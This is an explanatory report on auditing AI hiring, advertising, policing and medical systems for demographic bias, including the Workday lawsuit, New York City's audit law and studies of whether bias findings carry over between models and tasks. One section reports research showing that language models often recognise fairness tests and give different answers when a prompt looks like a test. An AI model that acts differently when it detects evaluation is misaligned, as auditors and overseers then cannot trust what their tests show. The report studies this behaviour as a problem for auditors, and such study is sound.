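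The ruling of June 22, 2026 concerned California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the judge allowed these claims because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. If the plaintiffs prove their case, Workday would be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are too. The judge dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because she had added it without permission.

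The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to sue on behalf of much larger groups. On November 10, Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

The plaintiffs have had little of the data an audit needs. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias tests confidential because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results for legal advice. She also ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data, since it has no right to obtain that data on demand. But she ordered it to produce its own workforce reports, because it uses the same tools to hire its staff (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

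Workday says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it. The absence of a measured skew is therefore weak evidence in Workday's favour. Workday has published one analysis, *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*, which gives outcome rates by group for its own use of Spotlight. It commissioned the analysis from an outside firm, Secretariat, and the data come from a single employer.

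The plaintiffs' rejections are weak evidence that the software is biased. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Most applications therefore fail whatever the software does. Some rejections came within hours, which suggests automation, but a simple rule set by the employer, such as requiring a licence, could reject applicants just as quickly.

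Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This makes individual rejections weaker evidence against the software, but it does not rule out bias, because employers that had switched on a feature could still have rejected older applicants more often than those that had not.

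### Separating the software from the employer

A better test would compare how the gap between age groups changed when an employer switched a feature on. Suppose two employers have these interview rates:

| | Under 40, before | 40 and over, before | Under 40, after | 40 and over, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switched the feature on | 20% | 16% | 20% | 11% |
| Never used it | 20% | 17% | 20% | 16% |

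The gap grew by five percentage points at the first employer and by one at the second. The four-point difference is an estimate of the feature's effect. Comparing the two employers only after the software arrived would have given five points, because that figure includes a difference between them that existed beforehand.

The estimate assumes that the gap would otherwise have changed equally at both employers. This assumption would be wrong if, for example, the first employer had also begun advertising in places that attracted less experienced older applicants. The four points also reflect how recruiters reacted to the scores. One recruiter may reject everyone with a "low" match while another reads those applications more carefully, so the same scores can produce different gaps.

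Unlike observation of a deployed system, a counterfactual audit can isolate the model's response to a name or a graduation date, but it cannot show what recruiters do with the score. To measure both, an auditor would need the scores, the recruiters' decisions, a record of which applications they opened, and permission to send test applications.

Feedback loops are even harder to measure, because employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed. If recruiters interview only people with high scores, a later model trained on those decisions may repeat the pattern, and its predictions will look accurate because no low scorers were hired for comparison. The Workday plaintiffs similarly allege that the company trains its software on employers' existing workforces and so reproduces their biases. Workday disputes this.

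### New York City's required audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace decisions about hiring or promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool each year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit has to compare sexes, racial or ethnic groups, and combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the calculation is

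scoring rate = members of the group who score above the median ÷ all members of the group

impact ratio = the group's scoring rate ÷ the highest group's scoring rate

The impact ratio is calculated like the selection ratio, but it counts people who score above the median instead of people who are selected. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. It also does not require results for age or disability, so these audits could not settle the age claim against Workday.

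The median can also be the wrong cut-off. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each have 500 people above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them come from one group, the impact ratio is 20/80 = 0.25.

An auditor's independence can be limited. In *Responsible AI*, the hiring software company Eightfold describes its March 2026 audit by BABL AI. Eightfold itself ran the tests, on data from 2024 and 2025.

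Few employers have published audits. Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The rest may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tool is covered. Jump Trading's *Eightfold Bias Audit Summary*, for instance, takes no position on whether the law applies to the model. Employers with poor results have a reason to decide that their tool is not covered, so the published ratios are probably better than the ratios across all tools in use.

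*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that New York State auditors called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025. The city had misrouted complaints and checked published audits only superficially. It has agreed to most of the state's recommendations. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

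### Eightfold's comparison with general language models

Anzenberg and colleagues, who all work for Eightfold, compared the company's Match Score with nine general language models on about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024. They removed names and contact details, then had each model score how well the candidate fitted the job. They counted a candidate as successful if the employer invited them to an on-site interview, made an offer or hired them. To calculate the ratios, they treated a score at or above the model's median as a selection.

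The table shows Match Score and five of the language models. AUROC, also used in the chest X-ray tests, here measures how well the scores separate successful from unsuccessful candidates. The other columns give the lowest impact ratio for any group.

| Model | AUROC | Gender | Race | Race and gender combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
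| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.928 | 0.689 | 0.673 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

Match Score was the most accurate and had the smallest racial differences, but GPT-4o and o3-mini had smaller gender differences. Match Score selected 64.2% of women and 59.9% of men, while GPT-4o selected 68.4% of women and 68.2% of men.

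The low racial ratios mainly reflect gaps other than the one between Black and white candidates. GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian candidates, 68.5% of white candidates, 65.9% of Black candidates and 59.3% of Native American candidates. Its ratio of 0.774 is the Native American rate divided by the Asian rate. The Black rate divided by the white rate is 0.96.

These ratios also measure something different from the name swaps in counterfactual audits. The models received no names, so the differences must come from the rest of the résumé. They may reflect proxies for group membership, real differences in how well candidates fitted the jobs, or both. Anzenberg and colleagues attribute them to bias from the language models' training, but a selection ratio alone cannot establish that.

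The comparison also has a conflict of interest, since Eightfold sells Match Score, the product that won, and chose the data, the prompt and the measures. Unlike the language models, Match Score had been trained on earlier hiring data. The candidates came from Eightfold's audit dataset, so some recruiters may have seen a Match Score before deciding whom to interview. If so, the record of who succeeded would partly reflect the scores themselves, which would make the product look more accurate.

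The racial gaps are large enough to deserve an independent test. The language models are deep networks, but Eightfold's matching model may not be, since the company says only that it uses machine learning.

### Testing each release of applicant software

Employers' software changes more often than once a year, so an annual audit may describe a version no longer in use. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, propose an automated test that developers could repeat whenever they retrain or replace a model. Most of the research team works for the staffing company ManpowerGroup.

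Language models first write résumés with no clues to identity, including some for people who do not suit the job. The models then make versions that each add one signal of sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. A matching system ranks all the résumés against a job description. Software then calculates nine measures, corrects for multiple tests, and labels each result "pass", "investigate" or "fail". Including unsuitable candidates matters because a skew could put them on the shortlist as well as keep suitable candidates off it.

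Yashwant and colleagues' demonstration used five jobs and 100 basic résumés, each in ten versions, one of them neutral. The matching system was a language model that turns text into vectors, so it contained a deep network. No signal moved scores or shortlists beyond the chosen limits. Results were borderline on two other measures: how far candidates moved in the ranking, and how close to the top the best-qualified candidates ranked.

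One of the borderline results was for the neutral résumés, which contained no demographic signal, so it cannot be evidence of a skew. Like the flip rate, the average distance moved ignores direction, so it cannot show which group a signal disfavours.

The idea is sound, but a demonstration on invented résumés does not show that it would catch a skew in a commercial product. The signals have no race category. The reports also use stricter limits for researchers than for executives and lawyers, so a release could pass the looser limits and fail the stricter ones. A developer would do better to fix one set of limits in advance and run the old and new versions on the same résumés to see whether the update made a skew worse.

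### Who sees a job advert

Advert delivery can skew who sees a job before anybody applies. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job adverts on Facebook and gave them all the same target audience. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. The researchers had only an ordinary advertiser's access, so they could not see whether the delivery system used deep learning. Meta, Facebook's owner, has published deep networks for recommending content and adverts.

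An advert for one job may reach fewer women than an advert for another because fewer women are qualified for it. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann controlled for this in 2021 by pairing adverts for jobs with similar requirements but different gender balances, such as pizza delivery and grocery delivery. They found a gender skew on Facebook that qualifications could not explain, but none on LinkedIn. Competition between advertisers can also contribute to a skew. If other companies pay more to reach women, a neutral job advert may reach more men because showing it to them costs less.

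Two European equality bodies have since ruled against Meta. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's display of job adverts discriminated by sex. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, calling the practice indirect discrimination. Neither decision is binding as a court judgment would be.

An employer could not detect this skew from its own records. If few women see an advert, few will apply, and the employer could still select women and men at equal rates from a mostly male pool.

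### Police face searches

Britain's Police National Database lets officers compare a suspect's photograph with millions of custody images. The National Physical Laboratory tested the database's search algorithm for the government, which published the results in December 2025. At one of the lower match thresholds, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

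These are official test results for an algorithm that police were using, almost certainly a deep network, but they do not show how many innocent people officers went on to question. Police had raised the threshold to reduce the skew, then reversed the decision after forces complained about getting fewer leads. The skew therefore depended on the people who set the threshold as well as on the software.

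Officers are supposed to check each match, but the check can fail. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for shoplifting. A face search had matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry image of the shoplifter, and a security contractor who had not witnessed the theft had then picked him out of a set of photographs. This was weak confirmation, because the software had already selected him for looking like the person in the image.

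Williams's case is one of at least nine such wrongful arrests documented in the US. The rate is unknown because there is no full count of searches or mistaken arrests.

### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act classifies software that evaluates job candidates as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The version passed in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the date these duties would start to apply to hiring systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

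In the US, the federal government has retreated from enforcing liability for unequal outcomes. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give such cases less priority, more than a year before the Office of Legal Counsel called the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. Private claims continue. According to the court in the Workday case, a person who brings an age claim of this kind has to show a significant disparity, the specific practice responsible, and a causal link between them. Hiring records alone rarely establish the causal link.

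Some states have added their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, according to Mills. Since October 2026, Connecticut employers have been unable to defend against a discrimination claim by arguing that an automated tool made the decision. The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing, but good results do not guarantee protection.

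## Whether methods and findings carry over to other tasks and models

An auditor building on earlier work has to check separately whether the method and the finding carry over to another system, because one can carry over without the other. Name swaps work as well on a language model from 2026 as on one from 2023, but GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names in phone screens and several later models favoured Black ones. Methods can also fail to carry over. Bartl and colleagues' pronoun test did not work in German, and that failure doesn't show whether the German model had the stereotypes.

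### From one cue to another

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether different cues for the same group lead to the same conclusion. They sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2. In each prompt, a user asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether the way they had been treated was legal. The cue to the user's group was a first name, a stated label, an earlier conversation with a member of the group, or African American English.

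For each prompt, the researchers calculated how far the cue shifted the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue. They then correlated these shifts between cues. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues shifted the answers in the same pattern, and 0 that the patterns were unrelated.

| Cues compared, for the same racial group | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Different lists of names | 0.99 |
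| Different collections of earlier conversations | 0.92 |
| Names and stated labels | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

The correlation between the three name lists is little evidence that they agree on the gap between groups, even though they have few names in common. The shifts for Black names and white names also had a correlation of about 0.99, so most of the shift seems to come from adding any name, whichever group it suggests.

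The direction of a measured gap can depend on the cue used to signal race or gender, such as a name. Tonneau and colleagues examined nine combinations of model and task. At least two cues gave gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap, in eight of the nine for race and eight of the nine for gender. An auditor using a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Names rarely disagreed with the majority on race and never did on gender, while dialect disagreed in six of the nine racial comparisons.

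Not all of these disagreements are reversals. In two combinations, five of the eight cues disagreed with the majority verdict. If all five had pointed in the opposite direction, they would have been the majority, so some of them probably showed no clear gap. The gaps were also fairly small. The widest racial range was in OLMo2's salary advice, where the figures for Black users ranged from 8% lower to 0.6% higher than those for white users, depending on the cue.

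Noise probably doesn't explain the differences between cues, because GPT-5.2's average answers varied 5 to 18 times more across cues than across repeated runs. A better explanation is that the models detect some cues much more often than others. GPT-5.2 identified users as Black 99% of the time from a stated label, 9% to 36% of the time from a name (depending on the list of names), and less than 1% of the time from an earlier conversation.

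Cues also change the prompt in other ways. An earlier conversation makes it several times longer, and dialect changes its grammar. OLMo2 never identified a user as Black from African American English, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. A lower salary suggestion harms the user equally whether or not the model has guessed their race, so dialect can act as a proxy for race without such a guess. The dialect test has a weaker comparison than the others because it uses the same prompt in standard English with no cue as its reference, rather than a prompt in a distinctively white dialect.

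A result from one good list of names will probably hold for another, but auditors should not assume it applies to people whose dialect or past conversations reveal their group. The cue an audit uses to signal group should match how the system is used. Names make sense for a tool that reads CVs, while dialect matters more for a chatbot that never learns the user's name.

### From one question format to another

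The format of the question could affect the results as much as the cue does. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

The researchers sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applications at a time. To disguise the purpose of the rankings, they varied the applicants' qualifications as well as their names. They rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position in the list. This makes the groups comparable on average, although no single request contains a matched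 pair.

With three tasks, three formats and four group comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white ones, and women against men), there were 36 contrasts. None survived correction for multiple tests. Some of these null results are much firmer than others, as the equivalence tests for Black and white applicants show:

| Task | Rating | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | Firm | Firm |
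| Lending | Firm | Not firm |
| Triage | Firm | Not firm |

"Firm" here means that the data rule out a skew as large as the one in the aid benchmark, which was 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. The hiring ratings barely meet this standard, since they are consistent with an advantage of up to 0.084 points. The hiring rankings met it only after the researchers added 600 sets of four applications to the original 150.

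Smaller skews remain plausible. Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, and both confidence intervals excluded zero before the correction. In triage the difference was 0.003 points. When two of the models could reason before answering, their combined advantage for Black applicants in hiring fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

The planted disparities support these null results less strongly than the equivalence tests do, because the analysis reliably recovered only planted shifts of 0.25 places or more, and the disputed shift is 0.067.

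Being listed first improved rankings by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that list order mattered more. The models could return ties, so the results don't contradict Rozado's finding that models favour women when they have to choose between two CVs.

The reason the reversal did not appear is less clear. When the researchers gave the original aid requests to the same five models, both effects were in the published direction, but neither differed clearly from zero. The reversal may be specific to those requests, or it may have been weak to begin with. The null results also come from only 12 basic applications per task, so a set with more borderline candidates could produce a skew.

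### When a model recognises an audit

A finding may fail to carry over from an audit to ordinary use because the model responds differently to anything that looks like a test. To see how often models recognise one, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. The results depended heavily on how they asked:

| Applications in the request | Chose "fairness test" from a list | Described a fairness test in their own words |
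| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical except for names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised, with names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Disguised, with no racial contrast | 74% | 5% |

The models chose "fairness test" for about three-quarters of the disguised requests that had no racial contrast, so seeing that option in the list seems to have prompted the choice. The models' own descriptions are a better guide to whether the disguise worked, and by that measure it did. The second row suggests that the models were reacting to the near-identical copies and not specifically to race.

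Recognising a test afterwards does not show that a model changed its answers because of it. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, looked for such a change by making prompts look more or less like a bias test. They gave six open models physical attributes such as "a moustache" or "long hair" and compared the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". Some versions contained an explicit instruction or question, and some mentioned gender, for example by asking for a "gendered pronoun" instead of a "word". The change between two versions is

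shift = ½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

If the probabilities go from 70%, 20% and 10% to 40%, 20% and 40%, the shift is ½ × (0.30 + 0 + 0.30) = 0.30. The average shift in the experiment was about 0.5 for most models, which is very large. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction. Prompts that looked more like a test made "he" less likely and "they" more likely. Gao and Kreiss also reworded the prompts in two published benchmarks to make gender more prominent, which changed the measured biases and sometimes reversed them.

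The researchers emphasise that the shift does not necessarily mean the models know they are being tested. A model may have learned from its training text that passages about gender bias use "they" more often. Part of the shift could come simply from the wording, since asking for a "gendered pronoun" is different from asking for a "word".

A low score on an obvious bias test is weak evidence about how a model behaves in ordinary use. In Karvonen and Marks' hiring audit, for instance, racial gaps grew when the prompts became more realistic. Auditors can reduce this problem by using realistic requests, sending each application separately and varying the wording.

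### From internal scores to behaviour

An auditor could test a model once and skip the individual applications if a score calculated from the model's internal numbers predicted its behaviour in every task. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this for the Word Embedding Association Test. They made word vectors more or less stereotyped by changing the balance of the training text or by moving the vectors afterwards. They then used these vectors in systems that resolved pronouns or detected hate speech, and checked whether a higher association score went with a larger gap in errors.

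Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, there was no consistent relationship between how stereotyped the word vectors were and the size of the gaps. The relationship was clearest in English pronoun resolution with vectors from the program word2vec, where more stereotyped vectors tended to produce larger gaps. It disappeared with fastText, which builds each word's vector partly from fragments of the word.

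The choice of program could reverse a skew when the task and training text were the same. With fastText, unmodified English hate-speech detectors had precision ten percentage points higher for abuse aimed at men than for abuse aimed at women. With word2vec, it was four points lower for abuse aimed at men.

The relationship is weak partly because the score and the task often involve different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) recalculated the scores with words taken from the tasks themselves. The correlation became moderate to high for pronoun resolution but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even where the correlation was high, pronoun accuracy still differed between groups by about 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the association score was zero.

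Similar problems affect models whose word vectors depend on context. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure that strongly predicted behaviour when researchers calculated both on the same dataset. When the internal measure was calculated on a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in behaviour. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared several internal measures with the gender skew of five models trained to classify occupations. Some predicted the skew well and others poorly, so an auditor could reach a different conclusion by choosing another measure.

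Current chat models can also have strong associations that barely affect their decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames, which can signal social class. In one task, each model divided 100 probability points among levels of status, such as the prestige of the university a person with a given surname attended. Seven models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones, by 7 to 62 points.

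In a second task, the models scored applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. The applications were identical except for the surname. For five models, an equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than 0.10 standard deviations between elite and common surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash was one of the five, even though it had the strongest association, at 62 points. Results for the other three models were imprecise or borderline.

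Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so this correlation cannot rule out a strong link. There was also hardly any decision effect to predict. The Gemini result is more persuasive, because one clear case is enough to show that a strong association need not skew decisions. This may not hold for race or gender, or for tasks with vaguer criteria.

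GPT-4's word associations predicted its decisions in Bai and colleagues' tests, but the two tasks were closely matched. Together, the studies suggest that an internal or associative score is most informative about tasks that closely resemble the test. An auditor can use the score to decide what to examine, but should measure the system's decisions directly before concluding that it is or isn't skewed.

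### From a pretrained model to the system built on it

Developers usually start with a pretrained language model, which has already learned from a large body of text, and either fine-tune it on examples of their task or write a prompt. An audit of the pretrained model would be more useful if the model's skews carried over to everything built on it.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether changes to the skew in a pretrained model carry over after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they altered the model's skew by adding random noise to its word vectors, subtracting a bias direction from them, or replacing the model's weights with random ones.

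These changes made little difference to the finished occupation classifier. It recognised surgeons about 1.3 times as often when the biography had originally used "he" as when it had used "she", however strongly the researchers corrected the word vectors. Even when the model started with random weights, its skews across occupations correlated at 0.93 with the usual ones. In toxic comment detection, some changes modestly reduced the typical skew but not the largest ones, such as the skew against comments containing the word "gay".

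The fine-tuning data explained more of the skew than the pretrained model's bias did. A 10% rise in the share of women's biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates. Correcting the pretrained model's association between women and nursing corresponded to a change of only about 0.5%. But balancing the number of men's and women's biographies did not remove the skew. Steed and colleagues point out that resampling changes how often each group appears but not how it is described.

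Some corrections survive fine-tuning. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) first trained a model to reduce bias on one task, then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it on another task with no further correction. The skew was often smaller on the new task too. This is compatible with the results for subtracting a bias direction, because that method changes only the word vectors, while this one retrains the whole model towards a fairness goal.

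Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so skews are more likely to survive it. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compared the gender skew in four models' raw word probabilities with the skew in their answers to a multiple-choice prompt, across 40 occupations. The correlation was at least 0.94 for every model. For other attributes in a question-answering test, the lower bound on the correlation ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

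A high correlation means that the skews kept a similar pattern, but their size may have changed. If skews of 40, 20 and −20 points all halve, the correlation is still 1. In Llama 3 70B, for example, the average skew fell from 22% to 10% after prompting. The two measurements also used the same sentences, and the results in *Choose Your Lenses* suggest that this makes agreement more likely.

Sivakumar and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The pronoun skew shrank somewhat, but its pattern across occupations hardly changed, with correlations above 0.98 for Mistral and Falcon. Wang, Shen and Thaler found that tuning made models' preference for women in hiring about five times as strong. The effect of tuning on gender skew can evidently differ between tasks, so an auditor who has tested a model's pronouns still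 has to test its hiring decisions.

### From one hospital to another

An unchanged model can develop a skew on new data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues examined whether medical imaging models that are fair on data like their training data remain fair on other data in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), a preprint of the study, describes 3,456 models trained on chest X-rays from Boston. Several standard corrections narrowed the gaps between groups on the Boston data with almost no loss of overall accuracy.

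The researchers then ran the models on X-rays from other places, including Spain and Vietnam. Overall accuracy carried over well, in that the models that were best in Boston were generally also best elsewhere. Fairness was much less predictable. For 16 combinations of a medical finding and a protected attribute, they correlated the size of the gap in Boston with its size on the new data:

| Correlation between the gaps | Combinations |
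| --- | --- |
| 0.5 or higher | 8 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| Negative | 5 |

The correlation between models' gaps in Boston and their gaps elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs when patients were grouped by age, so an auditor could have relied on the Boston result. The correlation was −0.50 for a collapsed lung when patients were grouped by both sex and race, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere.

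A gap between groups can open when results on new data worsen more for one group than for another. A model trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at almost the same rate. On the Boston data, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and only 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Thresholds may be part of the reason. Lotfinia and colleagues traced many racial gaps to them, and a threshold that suits both groups at one hospital may suit only one at another.

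Yang and colleagues found that the models whose internal activity revealed least about patients' demographic groups often had the smallest gaps between groups at new sites. They suggest choosing models this way when data from the new hospital is unavailable. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on this as a general rule. It tested several kinds of classifier trained on the internal activity of Rad-DINO, a large pretrained X-ray network. The network's early layers contained the least readable information about race but led to the largest gaps between groups.

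Yang and colleagues compared whole networks, while Gupta and colleagues compared layers of one network, and early layers may simply be worse at representing disease. Still, measuring how much racial information a network contains is not a safe substitute for measuring its errors at the hospital that will use it.

A performance gap that recurs across datasets may reflect how common the disease is in each group rather than how well the model reads each group's images. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, one network had its lowest F1 score for patients under 40 in all three datasets. F1 combines precision with the share of positive cases the model detects, and precision depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a model detects 80% of ill people and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones in every age group. Its F1 score is 0.80 in a group where half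 the people are ill and 0.44 in a group where a tenth are. If younger patients had fewer findings, the network's F1 score would be lower for them even if it read their X-rays equally well.

Few researchers check whether fairness carries over. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that classify images of unborn babies. Only 27 tested the model at a hospital that had not supplied training data, and only 11 compared groups of mothers. Five of those 11 found significant accuracy gaps of more than five percentage points between groups defined by body mass index, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy. No study reported a correction validated on new patients.

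### What an auditor has to rebuild

Most of the statistical methods carry over without change. McNemar's test, for instance, works on any set of paired yes-or-no decisions, whether they come from a bank's model or a chatbot. The audit materials are harder to reuse, because they depend on the input the model takes and the people it serves.

| Method | What it needs | What to rebuild for a new model or task |
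| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rates by group | Correct answers and group labels | The labelled test set |
| Counts of free-running output | Many outputs and a baseline | The prompts, the labelling of outputs and the baseline |
| Counterfactual pairs | Permission to send inputs, and cues the model detects | The base cases, the cues and the noise floor |
| Rule mining | A large table of decisions | The conversion of text or images into attributes |
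| Rule extraction by queries | Yes-or-no answers to chosen inputs | The template, plus repeated queries if answers are noisy |
| Automated search | Software that generates plausible cases | The generator and the check for unintended changes |
| Internal inspection | The model's weights | The directions or components, and a test of their effect on decisions |

The next table gives an example of each method on each kind of model. A dash means that none of the audits discussed so far has tested that combination, though other researchers may have.

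| Method | Tabular models | Image classifiers | Language models | Image generators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error rates by group | Zhou and colleagues, on a simple model | Aslam and colleagues | *WinoPron*, for pronouns | Usually no correct answer |
| Counts of free-running output | Does not apply | Does not apply | Pan and colleagues | Contreras |
| Counterfactual pairs | Patel and colleagues | — | Gao and colleagues | — |
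| Rule mining | Zhang and colleagues | Aslam and colleagues, by ranking combinations of attributes | Zhang and colleagues, on a toxicity classifier | — |
| Rule extraction | Sabbatini, on models that are not deep networks | — | Blum and colleagues, on BERT and RoBERTa | — |
| Automated search | Akash and colleagues | — | Arcuschin and colleagues | Plitsis and colleagues |
| Internal inspection | — | Askari and Golnari | Karvonen and Marks | Plitsis and colleagues, to guide a search |
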